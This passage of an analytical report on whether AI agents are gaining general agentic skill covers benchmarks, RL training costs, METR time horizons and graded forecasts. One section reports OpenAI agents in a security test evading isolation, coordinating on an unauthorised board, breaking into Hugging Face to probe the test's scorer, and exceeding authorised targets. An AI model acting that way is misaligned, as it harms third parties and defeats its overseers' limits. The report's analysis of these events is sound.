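*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, tests whether agents improve as they work. It contains 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software, Lean proofs and games, and gives an agent at least 12 hours for each. Experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The agent can test its work any number of times and can also submit it to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. The agents ran in commercial coding scaffolds that condense long histories.

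Averaged over all the tasks, the best score an agent had reached after *t* hours closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

where *S*max is the highest score the agent would eventually approach, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steep the curve is. For example, if *t*mid is two hours and β is 1, the agent reaches 86% of its ceiling after 12 hours. If *t*mid is one hour, it reaches 92%.

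The curve is smooth only on average. On individual tasks, agents had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. The curve also records the best score so far, so it doesn't fall when an agent ruins its earlier good work. Several other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost as closely, so the exact formula matters less than the finding that agents keep improving for hours.

Agents that continued from their earlier work did better than agents that kept starting over. This is good evidence of learning within a session, because extra attempts alone would have helped both groups. ByteDance also found that the speed of learning doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. If that continues, in-context learning may make up for some of what models fail to transfer from training.

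But ByteDance chose tasks that allow steady improvement and built a judge for each, whereas Luna had no such judge in the shop. ByteDance's agents therefore had to correct their errors but seldom had to discover that they had made one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

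This looks like planning, because nobody had told the agents to study the scorer. They apparently chose this subgoal themselves, and they shared what they found. Choosing subgoals and pursuing them in an unexpected situation are both parts of general agentic skill.

The agents' actions looked "fairly random" to arielb1, who thinks they did not follow consistently from a goal. In arielb1's view, the agents were carrying out hacking routines that people had deliberately taught them, and a properly working GPT-5.6 would know that breaking into a company in case it held something interesting was a terrible strategy. The agents had not trained alongside many others doing slightly different tasks, and arielb1 suspects that the message board was unfamiliar enough to make them malfunction.

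METR's conclusion about motive deserves more weight than arielb1's, because METR investigated the agents' behaviour while arielb1 relied on published descriptions. But the agents could have had a steady aim and still pursued it with rehearsed methods and poor judgement. The number of agents that took part is also weak evidence of coordination, because copies of one model that read the same messages will often do the same thing, even if none of them has a plan for the group. Better evidence would be agents dividing the work sensibly, or dropping a method once it stopped serving their aim.

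OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that Astra did so in none. But in the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside the limits far more often than Sol did. The versions and safeguards differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a model can learn to respect limits in one kind of situation and not in another.

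### Uneven progress

Models have improved fastest at discovering the rules of a small world and planning within it. They are also getting better at using frequent feedback over many hours. These abilities are part of general agentic skill, and the 2026 results are evidence against the expectation that models would lack them for years.

Models seem to be improving more slowly at carrying out long routines reliably, judging by Astra's results on business tasks. They also seem to be improving more slowly at deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, a skill Greenblatt found lacking in his agents.

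Other parts of this ability have no good test. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't tell players the goal of each game, but every game has one, and players can tell when a level is over. ARC Prize itself notes that the rules are fixed and the goals closed-ended. A business owner deciding whether to seek more customers or charge existing ones more gets no such clear signal of which choice is right. The games also don't test whether an agent notices when a plan that worked last month has stopped working without any obvious sign.

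Luna's shop tests these things, but only once. If it fails, the cause could be the agent, the location or bad luck. Telling these causes apart would take dozens of similar shops, some with human managers, running long enough for early mistakes to matter.

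## Could the missing skills be added one environment at a time?

When a model lacks a skill that customers would pay for, the laboratory usually builds or buys environments in which a model can practise it, and adds them to the next large training run. Then the laboratory looks for the next missing skill. If this worked for enough skills, models might do most jobs without becoming good at handling unfamiliar situations, because few situations would still be unfamiliar.

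For Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. The first environments covered mathematics and code, but demand is now growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One environment might be a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. The model has to find the growth rates of a list of companies, and a program compares its answers with the correct figures. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, and that more than 35 new companies sell environments.

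Training tasks are unusually easy to create for coding because programmers, unlike lawyers and accountants, publish much of their work together with tests for it. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and passed afterwards, which left 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from public software.

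### A return to expert systems?

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains much of what people credit to better algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable, mainly because its training data is larger and much closer to the skills that tests measure. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child who has been drilled for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The first child will do much better even if both have the same natural ability.

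Training models on worked examples and practice tasks supplied by experts reminds Millidge of expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, which applied rules that engineers wrote down after questioning specialists. He argues that if models still need so much help, they must lack the core ability to learn that a truly general intelligence would have. He expects that covering every human skill this way would cost too much, take too long and be unlikely to lead to superintelligence. He admits that he is relying on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

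The comparison with expert systems is only partly right. An expert system could apply only the rules it had, whereas agents trained on several code repositories also get better at working on repositories they weren't trained on. But in both cases people have to find out what a job requires and put it into a form the machine can use.

One commenter replied to Millidge with what he called the opposite hypothesis, that the companies have built an economic engine that can keep adding skills until it has transformed most of the economy. It would need far more data per skill than a person does, but it might still automate most jobs within a decade or so. The commenter also expects models to pick up some skills that nobody trained, to help build the next environments, and to help researchers find better learning methods. Help with building environments would only let the companies add skills faster,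 but either of the other two developments would end the narrow-improvement scenario if it went far enough.

### What would it cost?

The commenter asked what it would cost to train models for every major job the way they are being trained for mathematics and code. Published prices allow a rough estimate. Barber and Denain heard that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000.

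The laboratory must then pay for the computing power to train on each task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that the model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens (fragments of text), and that a million tokens cost $15. This comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the laboratory uses the task in five training runs.

Suppose one occupation needs 25,000 tasks, about as many as DeepSeek used for code, and 20 simulated applications. The second number is a guess.

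| Cost for one occupation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 20 applications at $20,000 to $300,000 | $0.4 million | $6 million |
| Computing at $2,400 per task | $60 million | $60 million |
| Total | $65 million | $116 million |

Computing makes up just over half of the high estimate and about nine-tenths of the low one. The simulated applications add little to either estimate, because each one is used for many tasks.

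OpenAI's GDPval test covers professional work in 44 occupations. Training a model for that many would cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion. Training it for a thousand would cost $65 billion to $116 billion if no work could be shared between occupations, which is three to six times what OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. That is a lot for one company, but Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If this kind of training could automate their jobs, it would be cheap by comparison. Millidge's objection about expense is therefore weaker than his doubt that the skills would ever add up to general intelligence.

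The estimate depends heavily on how long the attempts are. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guesses that training on a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000 in computing. At the low end of that range, writing the tasks would cost more than training on them. Erdil and colleagues' company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories decide that buying cheap tasks wastes money in the end. But exclusive rights to a task cost four or five times as much as shared ones, so the high figure for tasks could rise to about $250 million.

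The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality than money. Finding experts is fairly easy, but someone has to manage them and make sure they aren't using a language model to do the work. Tasks also become less useful as models improve, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. Models can already produce simple environments in bulk. Hugging Face's *Environments* lists one generated set of 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that a large number of hastily generated website copies were too buggy to use.

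Adding up the cost of each occupation also assumes that learning a new skill leaves the old ones intact. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, the model improved at programming but still not on every task.

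They then compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after the mathematics training. The average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They argue that RL makes a model favour strategies that work on its training problems, so it may do worse on a task that needs a different one. A laboratory can reduce this problem by training on many skills at once, but each new skill then changes a mixture that people have already spent time balancing.

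### What no laboratory can rehearse

These prices apply only to work that a computer can simulate and reset. If a laboratory trained a model on real shops and gave each shop the $100,000 that Luna received, a single group of 64 attempts would cost $6.4 million. It might take a year to find out which shops made a profit. Covering one occupation with 25,000 such tasks would cost $160 billion. The results would also be hard to learn from, because shops on different streets have different customers and shops on the same street would take customers from one another.

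A real election can't be repeated to train a model. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel uses the example of advising Lyndon Johnson in his 1948 Senate race in Texas. A laboratory could simulate the voters, but training would then reward whatever persuaded the simulated voters. If the designers had misjudged what Texans cared about, the model would learn their mistake. Real opponents also adapt, so a tactic that won one election may not work again.

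A mock business is easier to build, and Erdil and colleagues expect laboratories to train models on mock online shops within a few years. This could teach a model to control stock and adjust prices. It would be less useful for teaching it to respond to customer behavior the designers didn't anticipate.

Some tasks are too small to justify building an environment for each one. Dwarkesh Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but the training would be specific to how one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist has many other small tasks. Even 100 practice tasks at the lowest price would cost $20,000, whereas a new colleague might need only a few examples and a correction.

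### A project is more than its tasks

Training a model in a separate environment for every task might still not teach it to do the whole job. Steve Newman, one of the programmers behind Google Docs, argues this in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. A programmer who finishes one part of a large system also learns something about the rest of it, and twenty such small lessons may eventually persuade them that the whole approach is wrong. If a separate agent does each part and then discards its memory, no agent learns enough to reach that conclusion.

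Newman compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months. They could keep the entire system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr, a service that analysed records from complex web applications, took about 100 person-years. Midway through, its largest customer left and the company struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its main advantage was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, a minor detail of the original plan, and spent years rebuilding the product around that. Newman thinks he could not have done this in 2005, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have hindered his work on Scalyr.

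His argument has held up better than his forecast. He started from models that could complete two-hour tasks half the time, and calculated that task length would have to double about 16 times to reach a project of 100 person-years. At seven months per doubling, that would happen around 2035, or in the early 2030s if each doubling took four months. Just months later, Greenblatt gave a far higher estimate for large software projects, but only for those that are easy to check, which are about as close to a bundle of tasks as a large project can get.

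METR (2026) has a similar reservation about its own time horizons. Its tasks are self-contained, while most human tasks that take months require collaboration. A model with a three-year time horizon might be able to do a person's job independently, or it might need the usual feedback from a manager to complete a three-year project.

Laboratories can build environments for longer projects. Kourabi and Patel describe combining a chat application, a browser and a code editor, so that someone can message the model halfway through and ask for a different feature. But if an attempt took 50 million tokens instead of 500,000, computing would cost $240,000 per task under Erdil and colleagues' other assumptions, or $6 billion for 25,000 tasks in a single occupation.

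### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that expecting human-like AI soon conflicts with enthusiasm for training models in one environment after another. If models will soon learn on the job, he reasoned, there is no point in teaching them to use Excel beforehand, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near. By AGI he means roughly a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. People can start work without practicing every program they might use, so a system that learned as well as they do could too.

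The second half of the dilemma is convincing if Patel is right that most jobs depend on skills people can only pick up at a particular company. The first half is much weaker. Even if models learn to learn on the job in three years, an environment that costs $20,000 today could pay for itself many times over before then. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach a model once to use browsers and other common tools, rather than have every copy learn them separately.

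He argues that laboratories wouldn't need to train their models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides if they expected to automate AI research soon and to get everything else from that. But a laboratory can sell a model that makes good slides and spend the money on research. It may also be unsure when models will learn on the job, and so have good reason to prepare for that happening either soon or late. The purchases show only that laboratories don't expect models to pick up these skills unaided in time for the next product.

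Training in environments could also lead to models that learn on the job. Patel considers one version, in which RL produces an automated AI researcher that then discovers a better way to learn. He thinks it very unlikely that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that a learning algorithm can be far more general than the networks it trains. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to master either game. An AI with narrow skills might therefore discover a general learning algorithm, provided its skills included enough of AI research.

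Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, suggests a more direct route. He says RLVR is producing agents that can work out how to approach an unfamiliar problem and try something else when stuck. Such agents are good enough to start gaining experience in real work, which future methods could turn into lasting skill. In that case, the training he had called pointless would make learning on the job possible.

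So the dilemma is false, but its second half describes the narrow-improvement scenario well. Patel himself expected models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

### Does more RL still pay?

Building environments is of little use if RL needs impossible amounts of computing to learn from them. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL was approaching that point. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes his comparison of two charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much computing to answer questions raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much computing to match the 60-point gain.

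Ord also estimated that the computing used for RL would have to grow a million-fold to produce a gain like the one from one GPT generation to the next. Earlier growth was affordable because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies that cost by 5.5.

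Epoch AI thinks the evidence is too thin for such a strong conclusion. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis of its charts, and Ord was working from a handful of points. Better methods can also improve the return on computing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) introduced a method called ScaleRL, whose scores rose more than twice as steeply as those of GRPO on comparable tests. But these experiments used far less computing than o1, so they don't show how much the largest training runs would gain.

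The ScaleRL experiments also fitted a curve that rises towards a ceiling. On a fixed set of tasks, more computing brings a model closer to the ceiling, but the gains eventually become small without a better method or different tasks. Cheng and colleagues used such curves to predict performance later in training, but their predictions were more reliable for some subjects and training mixtures than for others. A laboratory that knows how a model's performance in mathematics improves with more computing can't assume that its performance in accounting will follow the same curve.

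Ord also worried that RL helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. But lower costs don't help with a job that no model can do yet.

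Together these findings make an abrupt end to progress through RL unlikely, but they give no reason to expect a sudden leap from better environments either. Redwood Research argues that improvements in environments already drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so we should expect to need further improvements just to stay on the same trend. A laboratory could also stop training for safety reasons. A long enough halt would end the trend, and the scenario with it, without showing whether the training could have produced general agentic skill.

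### Remedies that would end the scenario

Continual learning would remove much of the need to build environments, because a model could learn a job by doing it. Dwarkesh Patel describes one possible method, on-policy self-distillation. A model that has worked through a long session acts as the teacher, and the same model without that experience is the student. The student attempts a task, and training adjusts its weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. The method doesn't require an answer key, and the student gets feedback on each fragment of text instead of one score for the whole attempt.

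The method can only preserve what the teacher has learned. It might have helped Luna remember its attendance policy, but not if Luna had never realised that lateness was a problem. The updates also have to work with the small amount of experience available in one workplace. The coding company Cursor's model learns only which edits programmers will accept, and it draws on more than 400 million requests a day to do so. Such a product is consistent with the scenario, but a model that could learn a different job at each company from a few months of ordinary work would not be.

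Patel also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could "dream" by building a simulation of its workplace and practising there. He points to EfficientZero, a program that played dozens of imagined Atari games for every real step. After two hours on an unfamiliar game, it could probably beat a human novice who had practised for just as long. But a business is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. A model would first have to explore an unfamiliar business and work out how it behaves. A model that could do this well would already have much of the general agentic skill that the scenario assumes is missing.

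A larger context window might have the same effect without changing the weights. New employees often need six months to become useful, and Patel asks what would happen if a model could fit those six months into a single session. This would continue current trends, but if the model could then learn almost any job, the scenario's other assumption would be false.

Each of these remedies could arrive gradually. In December 2025, Patel expected a laboratory to release something it would call continual learning within about a year, but thought that matching people's ability to learn might take another five to ten years. During that time, a model might learn an office's filing system from a week's work there but still need a purpose-built environment to learn how to negotiate with the office's suppliers.

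## If the trend continues, does general agentic skill come with it?

A rising line on a chart of AI progress can mean that models are getting better at the same tasks or that they are learning new ones. The narrow-improvement scenario assumes that models will mostly get better at what they already do well. If they keep gaining new skills instead, general agentic skill could be one of the next.

Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that recent history suggests models will gain new skills. In 2021, models could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short snippets of working code. They began writing software on their own in 2025, and by August 2026 they were settling old conjectures every week. Anyone who assumed in 2021 that models would only improve at their existing skills would have missed both developments. The essay concludes that improvement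 without new skills is a strong prediction that does not fit this record, but it does not identify which skills will come next.

Language models' new skills came where they had plenty of training data or an easy way to check answers. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, by a former set theorist who now works on AI safety, contrasts models' dramatic progress in mathematics with their unimpressive record at managing a small business. If ease of checking explains the difference, the past few years give good reason to expect more checkable skills, but much less reason to expect general agentic skill.

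This explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, however. Pretraining text touches on almost everything people do, so whenever a model gains a skill, somebody can find data it might have learned from. The explanation is useful only if it predicts which skills will lag. It does predict that some will, such as running a business or choosing what to research, and those have lagged so far. Persuasion fits less well, because models now beat professionals at it even though no program can check an argument.

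### The laboratories' bet

The labs hope that training in thousands of varied environments will produce the skills they can't train directly, including a general method for figuring out an unfamiliar environment. In the experiments on transfer, training in more environments helped, but no experiment produced a general problem-solver.

Even Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, isn't sure that scaling will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

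Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models will never produce human-level AI. He wants a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than each word or pixel. A second system would act and learn from the consequences. An agent that could predict the results of its actions could compare plans before trying any. On command, a robot using Meta's version of this design moved objects it had never seen before.

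Language models may already learn something similar. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board anyway. In a later study, a model learned to give almost flawless driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. Such a model would probably do well on ordinary trips and badly when it had to improvise, so a high score on familiar tasks can hide the weakness LeCun worries about.

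David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on RL until 2026, objects to how language models are trained rather than how they are designed. He studied under Rich Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" is that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat building in human knowledge. Defenders of scaling can cite that lesson too. But Silver wants AI to learn by trial and error, without imitating human data at all, whereas a language model learns mostly from human text and is then refined with RL. An untrained system acting at random almost never succeeds at anything harder than a game, a problem that pretraining largely avoids and Silver's approach has to solve.

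The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main complaint is about reliability. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that in 2025 agents had not proved reliable and many people saw diminishing returns to scaling. He sees promise in hybrids of neural networks and older methods based on explicit rules. Yuan Cao, whose company builds such hybrids, compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven. His company's system proposed a 3D-printed material modelled on a butterfly's wing, but Claude Opus 4.8 suggested something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem.

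These critics, like Byrnes, whose doubts are mainly theoretical, disagree about what is missing. Several also have money at stake, since LeCun's and Silver's new companies have each raised more than $1 billion. The laboratories have even more money at stake in the opposite answer.

### The dispute under *A Bear Case*

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that none of the known ways of improving language models will produce general agents. He thinks a model can solve only a scattered set of problems, those whose solutions appeared in its training data and very similar ones. A model may therefore do one task brilliantly and fail at another that any person would find just as easy.

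Ruthenis takes real agency to mean staying on target after a task has become much more complicated than the patterns the model memorised. He thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been. In his view, they had memorised more patterns, which made them useful for slightly more tasks and hid the weakness for longer.

One commenter agreed that staying on track through long tasks was the most important skill, but thought models had been gaining it for several years and would gain more from varied RL environments. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only to tasks up to a fixed length. He had once thought reasoning models would discover a compact method that let them reason productively for as long as necessary. Instead, each model could reason usefully only up to a certain length, and OpenAI had to scale up training to raise that limit. He expected agents to follow the same pattern,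 with each extension requiring far more computing power, perhaps exponentially more.

That guess about computing power can be tested. If each extra hour of work required twice as much computing power, computing power that doubled at a steady rate would add the same number of hours every year. METR has instead found that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles at a steady or increasing rate. Better training methods may explain part of this growth, but the finding is still evidence against the steepest version of his claim.

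Another sceptic in the discussion thought models' success on a long project would depend on whether a new worker could take it over halfway through. If Alice had worked on a project for months and Bob could replace her after a brief look at her notes, the sceptic expected future models to manage it. The sceptic expected them to struggle if Alice had built up knowledge of her company's people and systems that existed nowhere on the internet. The large software projects that Greenblatt's agents attempted a year later fit this forecast well. Ruthenis replied to the sceptic that someone in the middle of a task often doesn't know which information will matter later, so work that could be handed over in principle may be hard to hand over in practice.

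He also made predictions that we can now check:

| Prediction in March 2025 | What has happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | The best score on its hardest level reached 97.6% in September 2026 | Somewhat early |
| GPT-5 will be a smaller advance than GPT-4.5 was, and the pattern will continue through GPT-6 | GPT-6 Astra made large gains in mathematics and unfamiliar games, but none on one broad index | Mostly wrong |
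| Longer reasoning will probably not solve mathematics | Models have settled many open problems, and Claude helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis | Looks wrong, though much remains unsolved |
| RL will make models reliable only in fixed environments | Three models scored above 97% on private, unfamiliar games in November 2026 | Wrong for small worlds, open for businesses |
| Reports of AI systems innovating on their own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | OpenAI's first Erdős claim was wrong, but many later proofs hold up | Right for 2025, wrong for 2026 |
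| Models will be useful tools in the 2030s, but not broad agents | The date has not arrived | Open |

The prediction about GPT-6 is hard to grade because Ruthenis was thinking of models trained with about 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier generation, and we can't tell from a product's name how much its maker used. His claim about pretraining alone could still be right. But he also dismissed RL and longer reasoning as ways to reach general agents, and those methods have done far more than he expected.

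He made an exception for mathematics. If models solved it, he wrote, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Models have not solved mathematics, but they have come much closer than he thought likely. This progress is strong evidence against his view that models succeed only on problems similar to ones whose solutions they have seen. It is weaker evidence against his doubts about long, messy work, because a mathematician can state the goal in one line and a program can check the proof.

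### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure progress at long work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, ranging from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects that take people many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then ran each model about eight times per task and fitted its chance of success, *p*, to the curve

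*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time successful people needed, β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

Hilton found that β was close to 1 for most of the models METR tested. At that value, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks but would reach 98% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR has too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 98% with confidence.

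A longer task gives a model more chances to slip and is more likely to contain one step that is too hard. Either could explain why success falls with length. Better error correction would help with slips, while a hard step may require a new skill. Both explanations fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from a rising horizon which problem models are overcoming.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every 207 days, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons* gives a slower rate of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of computing and laboratories can no longer expand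 it so cheaply.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would happen in January 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in April 2028 if each takes 207 days. METR will need new tasks to measure a horizon that long. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring. The uncertainty is large even for much shorter horizons. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Report* estimated that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

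Some of METR's evidence suggests that general agentic skill has been improving. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The o1 failures came on harder tasks, so the two samples are not directly comparable.

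They also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If models were only getting better at tidy work, we would expect the gap to widen.

But even the messiest of these tasks are tidier than a typical job. Nearly all involve software or AI research, and a program scores them. Success on them is therefore only weak evidence that an agent would notice if its goal had become the wrong one.

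The human times can also mislead because they depend on how well the person knows the system. When METR used real repairs to its own software as test tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take an experienced employee between 27 minutes and about an hour and a half. A model's horizon is much shorter when measured by the employee's time, because the employee has learned the system and the model starts afresh.

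Companies offer work trials because a person doing a job well for a week is strong evidence that they would do it well for a year. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that models can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. A person who passes probably has skills that the trial didn't test, but we can't assume the same of a model that may have trained on thousands of similar trials.

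### Would horizons start to grow faster by themselves?

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, argues that horizons could grow faster than exponentially even if AI systems don't speed up research. It reasons that people can work on projects of any length because they have "meta-skills", such as planning and correcting mistakes, and that once a model has these, longer tasks should require few new skills. For example, it expects going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks to require far more learning than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, though both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

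Suppose we listed every skill models lack, along with the task length at which each first matters. Many would first matter in tasks of an hour or less, fewer in tasks of a week, and hardly any in tasks of ten years. If a model gained skills at a constant rate, the length of the tasks it could do would grow faster and faster. This assumes that the skills for long projects are as easy to learn as the others, but they may take longer to learn because examples are scarce.

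Hilton doubts that such meta-skills exist. He thinks a project of ten million working years may be much harder than ten projects of a million years each, because someone has to combine the results. He compares the argument to saying that chess programs should improve faster once they understand how the pieces work together, which hasn't happened. The AI Futures Project replied that chess programs are already far above human level, while its argument concerns AI systems reaching the level of the best people. It said that someone who can make steady progress for a million years would need no new agency skills to continue for ten million.

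Hilton also has a theoretical reason to expect ordinary exponential growth. When tasks are twice as long, a model gets half as much feedback for the same amount of work, so training should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, horizons should then grow exponentially too. He attributes the faster growth since 2024 to the rapid expansion of RL, which he expects to slow. The AI Futures Project largely agrees that the measurements so far don't settle the matter, and says it relies mainly on the conceptual argument.

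No real AI system is perfectly reliable, so even one better than people at everything would have a finite time horizon. If it succeeded at 99% of million-year tasks, it would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time. This counts against a simpler argument some people make, that such a system's horizon would be infinite and so exponential growth could never reach it. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* adds that if superintelligence did require faster-than-exponential growth, this might only show that current methods won't produce it.

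Progress in mathematics has since given Hilton reason to reconsider. He cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who noticed that the time people need to solve the problems models can solve was growing about tenfold each year. That time rose from five seconds for grade-school questions to about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models reached gold-medal standard in 2025. At that rate, it would have reached about 17 hours in 2026 and 1,700 hours in 2028, when Brown thought models might solve a Millennium Prize problem. They solved their first in 2026, two years earlier.

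Hilton says that if a careful study confirmed this acceleration, it would be substantial evidence against his argument and change how soon he expects AI to surpass people in other fields. Such a study would have to allow for the fact that we hear mostly about the problems models solved. It would also need a sensible estimate of how long a person would take on problems that most experts never solve. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would be wrong to call the proof a seven-year task, because so many others had failed. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability doesn't show a similar acceleration. If the acceleration is real but confined to mathematics, models may have learned to solve long mathematical problems without learning to do other kinds of long tasks.

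### Progress below the threshold

Skills that seem to have stalled may be improving in ways nobody is measuring. An AI safety researcher recently showed how this can happen by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to recreate an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. In it, a small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Both use a search program to choose their moves.

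The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts. Models had been meeting more of these requirements since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to produce a fully working experiment. The skill therefore seemed to appear all at once if only complete successes were counted. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a proper search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 got most of the program right but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the liar help its opponent. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded.

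In 2023 this task would also have looked impossible to train with RL, because no attempt would have earned a reward. Once some attempts were partly right, the same 14 requirements could distinguish better attempts from worse ones. So a skill that laboratories can't train today may become trainable simply because models get good enough to succeed sometimes.

This result may not apply to running a business. The researcher tested a single task, most of it programming, and the models' training data may have included discussion of the original paper. Models also eventually mastered the task. To learn how often hidden progress leads to success, we would need to track partial progress on skills that models still lack, including some they may never gain. For a shop, that could mean recording how soon an agent notices a problem and how many steps it takes to fix it, as well as whether the shop makes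 a profit.

### What forecasters expect

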